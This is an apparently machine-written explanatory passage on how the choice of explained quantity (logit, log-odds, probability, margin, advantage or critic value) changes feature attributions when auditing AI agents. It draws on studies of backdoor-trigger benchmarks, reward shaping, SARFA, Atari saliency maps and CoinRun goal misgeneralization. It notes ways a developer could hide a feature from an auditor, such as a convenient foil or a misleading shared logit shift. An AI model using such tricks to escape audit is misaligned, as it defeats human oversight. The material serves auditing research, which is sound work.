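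Nguyen's comparison of the three scores on a language model also used Integrated Gradients. The attributions for log-probability and probability agreed least, even though both scores rank the possible next tokens in the same order. The five prompt tokens with the most credit overlapped by only 43% for this pair, compared with 60% for logit and log-probability.

Some of this disagreement could be numerical error. The model, OLMoE, sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and this selection can change abruptly as the input moves along the path. In another of Nguyen's experiments on the same model, the sum of the credits differed from the total it should equal by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. The study didn't test which of the three rankings best predicts the effect of removing tokens. It is good evidence that an auditor has to name the score, but not that any one score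 is preferable.

### When the probability is close to 1

Attributions of probability are a problem when the policy is confident, because the probability saturates, or flattens, near 0 and 1. With two actions, the gradient of an action's probability π is π(1 − π) times the gradient of the margin. That factor is 0.25 when π is 0.5 but only 0.011 when π is 0.989.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives an example from November 2026 in which two redundant cues support the same answer. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)), which equal the margin when there are two actions, from 4.5 to 2.8. The answer's probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. The probability of the other answer rises from 1.1% to 5.7%, yet an auditor could easily dismiss the cue's credit of 0.046 as negligible. If the other answer is a dangerous action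 and the agent faces this decision a thousand times a day, losing the cue raises the number of dangerous actions from about 11 to 57 a day.

Delaunay's study audits language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of text, for jobs such as screening prompts or authorising an agent's tool calls. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.987 that a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech needed immediate care. Removing any single word changed this by less than 0.01, and one-at-a-time removal ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words. KernelSHAP, which removes words in groups, ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest when applied to the log-odds. When applied to the probability, it had the same three words in its top five but put "ambulance" second. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing words in groups,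 and switching to log-odds added a little.

The scale hardly mattered on ordinary text. Across six of these models and 100 texts, the probability and log-odds versions each did slightly better when Delaunay used that version's own scale to measure the effect of removing the top words, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The scale mattered more for recovering how two features combine. Delaunay gave the models artificial rules, such as classifying a case as urgent if either of two code words appears, or only if both do. The interaction, which is how much the pair changes the target beyond the sum of the separate effects, distinguishes these rules. It is negative when either word is enough and positive when both are necessary. Interactions in log-odds recovered the either-word rule in 97.5% of cases, compared with 87.7% for probability. They recovered the both-words rule in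 91.1% of cases, compared with 100% for probability.

Log-odds do worse on the second rule because the probability is close to zero when a word is missing. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds but hardly affects what the model does. An auditor can usually find out which kind of rule applies before choosing a scale by running the model with neither word, each word alone and both words. This check gave the correct sign of the interaction in at least 98% of cases. It would also work for an agent that should stop at either of two warnings, or one that needs two approvals before it acts.

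### Conflicting advice from image classifiers

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the correct answers, and the gradient of the correct class's probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss. Getting the same information from logits requires the gradients of all of them. Lerma and Lucas suggest probabilities for path methods like Integrated Gradients, but logits for methods like Grad-CAM, which take the gradient at one point and therefore suffer from saturation.

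Yang, Akhtar and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024). They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a trigger pattern that makes the network output a class chosen in advance. Since the trigger causes the wrong output, a good attribution should highlight it. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with pixels from the clean image and checked whether the trigger still worked. They also measured how much of the trigger the highest-scoring pixels covered. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and similar methods did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

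These results don't show that logits are safe to use in an audit. The benchmark measures how well attributions locate a trigger, and nobody had added a misleading g to the networks' logits. The part the logits shared was evidently harmless enough there, but an auditor can't assume this about a network from a developer with a stake in the result. An auditor seems to lose little by avoiding the raw logit. For the path methods, Yang and colleagues found that a contrastive target, which compares the chosen class with others, performed about as well.

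They also report that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew, and attribute this to the softmax. The evidence is weak because they tested only three image collections, which differ in more than their number of classes. Nguyen found large differences on a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the choice of score is unimportant when an agent has many possible actions.

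### Margins depend on the foil

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea of a foil to language models. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explanations of a single word usually attribute the prediction mostly to the token just before it, here "from". Yin and Neubig instead explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", or rather than "walking". This probably helps because "from" makes all such verb forms more likely, and much of that effect cancels in the margin.

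The two foils lead to different explanations of the same word. The office agent shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that it can also ask a supervisor, and that the logit for asking is 2m + c. The three logits are then 5 for complying and 3 each for refusing and asking, and the probability of complying is 0.79. The margin over refusing is still 2m, so the message gets all the credit. But the margin over asking is

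(2m + 3c) − (2m + c) = 2c

and now the notice gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, but each shows only half of what keeps the probability of complying high. Removing either feature lowers it to 0.47. An auditor who looked only at the margin over refusing would miss that, without the notice, the agent is as likely to ask a supervisor as to comply.

This gives a developer another way to make a feature disappear, by choosing a convenient foil. The auditor can guard against it by computing the margin over every alternative that the agent might realistically take. When there are too many, the log-odds of the action against all the others avoid the need for a foil:

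log(π_a / (1 − π_a)) = z_a − log Σ_{b≠a} exp(z_b)

Adding g to every logit leaves the log-odds unchanged, and the most likely alternatives affect them most. For the office agent, removing either the message or the notice lowers the log-odds by 1.43. Delaunay chose this target for questions with several answers because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary reference class. But it mixes all the alternatives together, so it can't show why the agent complied instead of asking a supervisor in particular.

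A margin also leaves out how likely the two actions are. If an alarm raises only the logit of an emergency stop, complying and refusing can both become very unlikely while the margin between them stays the same. To find out what makes a dangerous action likely, an auditor needs its probability or its log-odds. The margin suits the narrower question of why the agent took one action instead of another.

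### The metric in activation patching

Researchers who study a network's internals face the same choice. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, overwrite some of its activations with values from a run on another prompt, and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares several measures in an experiment on the language model GPT-2 medium. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers appears as a jump in probability. A measure based on the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and shows none of the other changes. According to the guide, such all-or-nothing measures are better for confirming a hypothesis than for exploring.

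The measure can also change which part of a prompt seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports factual recall experiments that patch the larger GPT-2 XL at different token positions, and gives a ratio for how strongly the effects concentrate on the last token of the fact's subject. Corrupting the prompt by swapping tokens gave a ratio of 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. Adding random noise instead gave 1.74 and 0.77. Someone using probability would therefore attach more importance to the subject.

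An auditor can also count how many of the model's answers a patch flips. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports this count for a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. The researchers prefer to measure the fraction of the margin (the logit difference between the two names) that the patch removes. A patch can remove most of the margin without flipping any answers, in which case the count shows no effect. If an agent always takes its highest-scoring action, the count shows whether a change altered the decision, and the margin also shows how close the change came to altering it.

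### Tracing an action to its training data

An auditor may also want to know which training examples led to an action. Training-data attribution scores each training example instead of each input feature, and these scores also depend on the number being explained. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) chose this number to suit the setting. For classifiers with many classes, they used the log-odds of the correct class, f = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that class. The usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. This let them use a well-understood method for such classifiers without treating every pair of classes as a separate problem.

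A study from October 2026 returned to this choice. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, start from the relation between the gradients of the usual loss and of the negative log-odds, both with respect to the model's parameters:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the model predicts a training token with probability p = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss on that token is 1 − p, or 1%, of the gradient of its log-odds. The token that states the fact in question may be the one that the model has learned to predict confidently. TRAK multiplies its scores by the same factor at a later step, which partly undoes its use of log-odds.

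To compare log-odds with the usual loss, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents it had learned each answer from. For one question, a document containing the answer ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with the usual loss and 12th with log-odds. In one of the harder settings, a simple method that compares gradients found 1% of the right documents with the usual loss and 35% with log-odds. With log-odds, it found all of them when the researchers scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of the average over all tokens.

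These gains are much larger than those Delaunay found for input words, and one reason is mathematical. At a single input, the gradients of two scores for the same action differ by a factor that is the same for every feature, so it can't change how the features rank. In training data, each token has its own p, so the factor 1 − p differs between tokens and can reorder whole documents.

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on an existing benchmark of real facts by removing the documents that each method ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the method had found documents the model depended on. When the most documents were removed, switching TRAK to log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40%. The experiments cover only single-token answers, so they don't show how well log-odds would work for an agent's action that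 spans many tokens.

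## What does explaining the advantage reveal?

The margin between two logits leaves out whatever raises or lowers both equally. The advantage does much the same for expected returns. Rearranging its definition gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V is the same for every action in a state, so only A can make one action better than another. Since removal, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are additive, each feature's credit splits in the same way, as long as the baseline and the way of removing features stay the same:

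credit for Q = credit for V + credit for A

A feature that changes the value of every action can dominate an attribution of Q without affecting the choice, while the feature that decided the choice may get little credit.

### Low fuel and a pedestrian

A hypothetical driverless car can brake or go. Let f be 1 if its fuel is low and p be 1 if a pedestrian is ahead, and suppose that

Q(brake) = 99 − 40f − 4p

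Q(go) = 101 − 40f − 16p

With enough fuel and a clear road, going is worth 101 and braking 99, so the car goes. With low fuel and a pedestrian ahead, braking is worth 55 and going 45, so it brakes. The credits for the second situation, measured from a baseline of f = p = 0, are as follows.

| Target | Credit for low fuel | Credit for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Q(brake) | −40 | −4 |
| Q(go) | −40 | −16 |
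| Mean of the two | −40 | −10 |
| Q(brake) minus the mean | 0 | +6 |
| Q(brake) − Q(go) | 0 | +12 |

If a policy chooses each action half the time, V equals the mean of the two Q-values, and the advantage of braking is Q(brake) minus that mean, which is −1 + 6p.

The car braked mainly because of the pedestrian. With enough fuel and the pedestrian still there, braking is worth 95 and going 85, so the car would still brake. With low fuel and no pedestrian, braking is worth 59 and going 61, so the car would go. An auditor who explained only Q(brake) might wrongly report that the car braked mainly because of its fuel, and that the pedestrian counted slightly against braking. The pedestrian's credit for Q(brake) is negative because braking for someone is worth a little less than braking on an empty road, but the pedestrian lowers the value of going by four times as much.

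The imbalance can be far greater in trained agents. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for a Q-learning agent on the Atari game Seaquest, the best action's Q exceeded the second best's by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A feature with a credit of 0.3% of Q could reverse such a choice, and that credit would be invisible on most heatmaps. Sampling error is also a problem, because if KernelSHAP misjudged a credit by 1% of Q, the error would be nearly four times the gap between the actions. It is safer to compute the difference between the two Q-values on each altered input and explain that difference directly.

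### Reward shaping changes values but not advantages

Developers often give an agent extra rewards to help it learn faster, but this practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In one early experiment, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a safer form of shaping in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Klassen (2016) uses the bicycle example to explain it in a lecture of the same title.

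The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as a rough measure of how close it is to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps from s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In an endless run with γ below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. In a run that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Either way, shaping lowers the return of every run from s by Φ(s), whatever the agent does. For any policy,

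Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s) = A(s, a)

If the driverless car's developer sets Φ = −40f, the new values are Q′(brake) = 99 − 4p and Q′(go) = 101 − 16p, and the fuel's credit for Q(brake) goes from −40 to 0. With Φ = −4p, the pedestrian's credit goes to 0 instead. The car's preferences are the same in every case, and so are the advantage credits, which are 0 for the fuel and +6 for the pedestrian. This is the counterpart, for values, of the shift invariance of softmax. Two agents with the same preferences can have very different value attributions, even if nobody has tampered with either one.

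The difference can arise even without extra rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that adding the potential to a learner's initial Q-values leads to the same updates as shaping its rewards. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave indistinguishably. But the learner with the added potential starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s), and they stay higher by that amount throughout training.

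Shaping is still in use, and the potential may change while the agent learns. In the 2026 paper on vision-language models, the potential function improves throughout training. An auditor who compares value attributions from two checkpoints of such an agent could mistake a change in the potential for a change in the agent.

Conversely, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions give a policy the same advantages, they can differ only by potential-based shaping and by changes that leave each action's expected immediate reward the same. The advantage therefore keeps all the information about the rewards that Q contains, except for a function of the state that shaping can set arbitrarily. An auditor who needs to explain V should first ask the developer for the potential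 and add it back.

Advantage credits depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the credits but doesn't change the optimal policy, the signs of the credits or the ranking of the features.

### Where the advantage fails

If a policy always takes the action with the highest Q, V equals that Q, and the chosen action's advantage is zero. As long as the same action remains best, small changes to the input leave the advantage at zero, so its gradient is zero for every feature.

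Methods that use a baseline still give an answer for the car, but an unhelpful one. Under this greedy policy, the advantage of braking is

A(brake) = min(0, −2 + 12p)

The advantage of braking rises from −2 without the pedestrian to 0 with one, so the pedestrian gets a credit of +2. The credit would still be +2 if going with a pedestrian ahead would lose 1,000 points instead of 16. To reflect the larger loss, the auditor needs to name a foil, here going, and explain Q(brake) − Q(go). The pedestrian's credit for this difference is +12, and it would increase with the loss.

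A milder version of the problem affects any policy that is nearly certain of its choice. With two actions a and b,

A(a) = (1 − π(a)) · [Q(a) − Q(b)]

If braking is worth 10 more than going and the policy brakes 99% of the time, the advantage of braking is only 0.1.

The advantage also leaves out any danger that all the actions share. Low fuel lowers the value of every action by 40 points, perhaps because the car may end up stranded on a motorway, so it gets zero credit when the advantage is explained. An auditor who wants to know whether the car is in danger should explain V, computed from the unshaped reward. The auditor could split Q by type of reward to find out what kind of harm is involved.

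A danger that all actions share now may result from an earlier choice. When the car passed its last filling station, low fuel presumably made stopping much better than driving on, so explaining the advantage at that step would have given the fuel a large credit. After an accident, an auditor may have to go back to the last step where the available actions still led to different outcomes.

### Log-probability as a soft advantage

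For one kind of agent, an auditor can explain an advantage without any value estimate. Maximum-entropy agents maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Skalse and colleagues write the resulting policy as a softmax over a "soft" version of Q, which includes future bonuses:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q_soft(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

A larger β means a smaller bonus. Taking logarithms gives

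log π(a | s) = β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]

where V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b)). The expression in square brackets is the soft advantage, so an additive attribution of the log-probability is β times an attribution of the soft advantage. If the car's two formulas described soft values and β were 0.1, the log-probability of braking would give the pedestrian +0.48 and the fuel 0. Dividing by β turns the 0.48 into a soft advantage credit of 4.8.

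That differs from the earlier +6 because V_soft is not a plain average. Ordinary advantages average to zero under the policy, but a soft advantage is never positive because a log-probability never is. Taking the difference between two actions' log-probabilities avoids this complication. For braking minus going, the pedestrian's contribution is 1.2, which is exactly β times the 12 in the table.

Skalse and colleagues also derive a formula for policies that apply softmax to the ordinary advantages of some base policy π₀:

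A(s, a) = (1/β) [log π(a | s) − Σ_b π₀(b | s) log π(b | s)]

An auditor who knows β and π₀ can therefore recover the ordinary advantage from the action probabilities.

The link between log-probabilities and advantages fails for a policy trained only to maximise its return. If driving on is better than waiting by 0.01, an optimal policy may drive on every time, just as it would if the gap were 100. Its log-probabilities then show which action is better but not by how much. A maximum-entropy agent satisfies the equation only once its policy matches its soft Q-values, which may not happen if training is incomplete. If β changes during training, log-probability credits from different checkpoints are on different scales.

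### Separate maps for value and advantage

The dueling network that Wang and colleagues introduced has one stream of layers for V and another for A, and adds their outputs to get Q. The sum alone doesn't determine its parts, because the network could add any amount to V and subtract it from every action's A. To settle this, the researchers subtract the average over actions from the advantage stream's output:

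Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − mean of A(s, b) over all actions b]

Subtracting the mean advantage makes the value stream estimate the plain average of Q over all actions, as in the car example, rather than the value of the agent's own policy. The researchers also considered subtracting the largest advantage instead. The chosen action's advantage would then always be zero, so its gradient map would be blank.

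"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows saliency maps for the value and advantage streams on two frames of Enduro, a racing game. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little when the road ahead was clear, but highlighted a car directly in front when the agent had to avoid it. This is what we would expect from the split, since the horizon and the score affect how well the game will go, while the car in front affects which way to steer.

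Two frames are only an illustration. The maps also show the absolute size of each gradient, so they don't add up to a map of Q. If brightening a pixel raises V by 3 and lowers the chosen action's advantage by 3, both maps highlight the pixel, but a map of Q leaves it dark. An auditor repeating this should also subtract the mean over actions before taking the gradient, because the advantage stream's raw output can contain a part shared by all actions, which cancels out of Q.

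### SARFA and the chess study

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which explains a chosen action using only an agent's Q-values. The motivating example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap. But removing it lowers the value of every move, so methods that measure the change in V or in the chosen move's Q mark White's queen as important.

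For each feature, SARFA compares the state s with an altered state s′ that lacks the feature. The first part of the score, specificity, applies softmax to the Q-values and measures how much the chosen action â loses:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

A change that affects all actions equally cancels out of this. The second part, relevance, leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the rest, which gives a distribution P_rem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far that distribution shifts between s and s′, and K = 1 / (1 + D) is close to 1 if it hardly shifts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

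S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For the driverless car, removing the low fuel changes neither part, so its score is 0. Removing the pedestrian lowers the softmax share of braking from almost 1 to 0.12. There is only one other action, so K is 1, and the pedestrian's score is 0.94.

Potential-based shaping does not affect SARFA, but the softmax makes it sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the developer divides every reward by 100, the car behaves the same way, yet the pedestrian's score drops to 0.06.

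SARFA's relevance term is also debatable for audits. In the chess position, removing the black pawn on c6 improves the alternative move, bishop to b4, but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. Puri and colleagues treat the pawn as irrelevant and design the score to suppress it. But the pawn is part of why Stockfish didn't play the other move, and an attribution of the difference between the two moves would credit it. Similarly, if a car swerves onto the pavement because a lorry blocks the only safe lane, SARFA may give the lorry a low score.

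The researchers tested the maps on forty chess players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000. Each player received fifteen puzzles, each shown either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. Greydanus and colleagues' method measures changes in the value or in the whole policy, and Iyer and colleagues' method measures the change in the chosen move's Q.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
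|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 s |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 s |

The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but these figures show that the poorly targeted maps were much worse than no map.

Solving puzzles differs from auditing an agent, though. Stockfish's move was the solution, so a map that highlighted the right pieces worked as a hint. In a further test on 100 puzzles, SARFA was also best at picking out the pieces that strong players considered important, but those players may not choose moves for the same reasons as the program. SARFA also removes one piece at a time, so it can miss pieces that substitute for each other, and it can't show that an empty square was important.

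### A benchmark on four Atari games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested whether saliency maps reflect the agent's calculations. They point out that a Q-learning agent's outputs are ambiguous because each combines the value of the state with the value of the action, so they scored every map twice, once for Q and once for the advantage.

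The researchers trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and took 1,000 frames from each game. They blacked out each frame, then uncovered its pixels in the map's order of importance, measuring the originally chosen action's Q or advantage at each step. With a good map, this value rises early, so the area under the curve is large. The table compares SARFA with Occlusion Sensitivity, a method that covers one patch of the frame at a time and records the chosen action's Q.

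| Game | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: Occlusion | Q: SARFA | Q: Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 3.08 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 3.16 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 5.65 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.01 |

SARFA did better than Occlusion Sensitivity in every game when the test measured the advantage, but worse in every game when the test measured Q. None of the SARFA maps the researchers inspected highlighted the in-game score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. As in Enduro, the score is a good guide to the value of the state but of little use for choosing the next move.

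The results depended just as much on how the test hid the pixels. When the frames started from random colours instead of black, SARFA's advantage score in Pac-Man fell to −0.74, below the −0.22 of a randomly generated map. SARFA maps made with noise instead of black patches scored 1.12 when the frames started from random colours, but did roughly as badly as random maps when the frames started from black. Scores also varied widely between frames, and in Breakout another method, LIME, did best on most measures. The benchmark is good evidence that the best method depends on the target, but it doesn't identify a reliable method for explaining the advantage.

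Huber and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced its weights with random ones, starting with the output layer. Randomizing only that layer changed the maps of Greydanus and colleagues relatively little, although it most directly affects the choice of action. The formula for these maps adds up the changes in all the outputs. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's output, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer.

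### Shapley values for the difference between two actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply Shapley values directly to the comparison with a foil. In their counterfactual Shapley values, the characteristic function for a set of features C is

u(C) = Q_C(s, a*) − Q_C(s, a)

where a* is the best action and a is the alternative. A second version averages this difference over the alternatives.

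In a small grid where moving right is always best, the researchers compared the values of the squares that each move leads to. From one corner, the first coordinate gets a credit of 3.2 for moving right and the second gets 7.8. The credits for trying to move up, which leaves the agent where it is, are 3.2 and 5.8. The first coordinate contributes equally to both moves, so the differences are 0 and 2. Moving down leads to a square with the same value as staying put, but comparing right with down gives differences of −1.1 and 3.1. An auditor therefore has to report the foil, the alternative that the chosen move is compared with, even when several alternatives are equally good.

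A pendulum task gave a similar result. In one state, the pendulum's angular velocity had a large negative credit for the best action, but the other actions shared most of it. In the average comparison, the angular velocity's credit was −1.15, while the first coordinate of the pendulum's position had a credit of 5.0 and was the main reason for the choice.

However, Shi and colleagues train a new policy for every subset of the features, which takes about a thousand training runs for ten features. Beechey and colleagues' objection to retraining also applies here, because the credits describe other agents and not the one under audit. If the agent has a Q-network, additivity lets the auditor make the comparison with less computation. The auditor can use the existing network to compute each feature's credit for the two actions, with the same baseline and removal method, and subtract one from the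 other.

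## What if the policy and the value estimate disagree?

Comparing the Q-values of two actions explains a choice only if the agent chooses by comparing them. A Q-learning agent chooses this way, but an agent trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, draws its actions from the actor's probabilities alone.

### How the critic influences the agent

The critic does its work during training. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, give the basic rule. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives a reward R, the policy's parameters move in the direction

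(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where b is an estimate of the reward to expect, such as the critic's. An action that turns out better than b becomes more likely. Averaged over the policy's actions, the part with b vanishes:

Σ_a π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Used this way, the critic makes training less erratic but doesn't change its average direction, even if the estimates are wrong.

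PPO usually also uses the critic's estimates in place of some of the later rewards. If the critic's estimate for a state is too high, actions that lead there look better than they are, and training can make the policy more likely to choose them. Developers of language models often use GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, so an auditor of such a model has no critic to explain.

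When there is a critic, it often shares most of its layers with the actor, but the two can use the shared features differently. Suppose the warehouse cart's shared layers produce two features, p = 1 if a person is ahead and d = 1 if the deadline is close, and that

margin of driving on over waiting = 2.5 − 1.5p

V̂ = 8.1 − 0.5p − 2.5d

With a person ahead and a close deadline, the margin is 1 and the critic's estimate is 5.1, as before. Attributing the critic's estimate assigns −2.5 to the deadline and −0.5 to the person, while attributing the margin assigns 0 to the deadline and −1.5 to the person. The critic's map would therefore be brightest on the deadline, even though the deadline has no effect on the cart's choice between driving on and waiting.

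### Actor maps and critic maps

Researchers have drawn separate maps for the two outputs since at least 2018, when Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied a blurring method to agents trained with A3C. The agents' final layer had one output for each action and one for the value. For each pixel position (i, j), the researchers blurred a small patch of the current frame I to get an altered frame I′, and measured

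S_π(i, j) = ½ Σ_a [z_a(I) − z_a(I′)]²

S_V(i, j) = ½ [V̂(I) − V̂(I′)]²

The actor's map, S_π, is blue, and the critic's map, S_V, is red. Both scores square the change in output, so neither map shows whether a patch raised or lowered the output. The maps also have different units, so a patch that is brighter in red than in blue doesn't necessarily matter more to the critic.

The researchers used logits for the actor because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. But logits bring back the problem of shared shifts, which change every logit equally and have no effect on the policy. In the first cart example, replacing the person with an empty aisle changed the three logits by −0.5, −2 and −2. The actor's score for the person would be ½ (0.25 + 4 + 4) ≈ 4.1, and more than 80% of this comes from the average shift of −1.5. Some of the sharpness of a logit map may therefore come from changes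 that don't affect the agent's behaviour.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues avoided this problem in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) by measuring the change in action probabilities. They compared an ordinary agent with one that reads each frame through four attention maps, which control how much information it takes from each region. The table shows what the maps from both studies highlighted.

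| Agent | Actor map | Critic map |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Greydanus and colleagues) | Ball and paddle | The corner of the brick wall where the agent digs a tunnel |
| Space Invaders, start of aiming (Greydanus and colleagues) | The next target | An alien that the agent has just destroyed |
| Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary agent (Mott and colleagues) | The area around Pac-Man | Mostly the score |
| Ms. Pac-Man, attention agent (Mott and colleagues) | The area around Pac-Man, more sharply | Paths further ahead |

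These differences make sense. In Breakout, a tunnel raises the expected return because it lets the ball bounce behind the wall and hit many bricks, but the next move depends on the ball and the paddle. In Space Invaders, the critic's map moved to the new target only shortly before the reward for hitting it. The two Ms. Pac-Man agents had similar actor maps but very different critic maps, so comparing only the critics could exaggerate how differently the agents choose their moves. However, these maps come from a single example frame.

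Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether their maps could reveal a cue that an agent shouldn't use. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and encoded the expert's most likely action in a few "hint" pixels at the top of each frame. Control agents received random hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by their play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hints only for the agents that could use them. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind, 48% thought the agent that relied on hints had the more robust strategy. With the maps added, this fell to 26%. This is good evidence that such maps can locate a strong, known cue, but the test didn't compare the actor's map with the critic's.

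### Past the end wall in CoinRun

An experiment with the platform game CoinRun shows how far the policy and the value estimate can diverge. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The coin was always at the right-hand end of these levels, next to a wall, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching it. The actor and the critic shared a convolutional network, with separate layers on top.

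When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

To find out what affected the critic's value estimates, the researchers averaged them over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made maps from the gradient of the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws too, and the gradient's signs were hard to interpret. The researchers could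 not rule out from the maps alone that the coin had some effect on the critic's output, so comparing images with and without the coin was more informative.

The results so far are also consistent with the actor heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the agent had been heading for the place where the critic's estimate was highest, it would have stayed there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

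| What the auditor examines | Goal the auditor would infer | Expected behaviour at the permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Collect the coin | Go wherever the coin is |
| Critic's estimate | Reach the end wall | Stop at the wall or return to it |
| Actor's behaviour | Move right | Pass through and keep going |

Only the last row matches what happened. If a delivery robot had the same fault, an auditor who inferred its goal from the critic might see no need for a barrier, expecting the robot to stop at the edge of its training area.

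The critic's estimates may not reflect a goal at all, which is a reason not to infer the agent's goal from them. The high estimates near the wall were correct in training, since the coin was always there. The area beyond the wall never appeared in training, so the lower estimates there may just be a response to unfamiliar images. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function, so a high estimate for the coin would not have shown that the agent was going to collect it.

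### Removing a feature found through the critic

Attributions of the critic can still be informative about behaviour, as an earlier experiment with CoinRun shows. Researchers trained a PPO agent for about 2 billion steps on the original game, where the coin is also at the end of each level. Since the coin gives the only reward, the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to attribute this output to the activations of a hidden layer, and grouped the results into features that correspond to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

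They then looked for moments when the result of an action differed sharply from what the critic had predicted. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. An auditor who treated every sharp change in the critic's estimate as a fault in the agent's decisions would have raised two false alarms.

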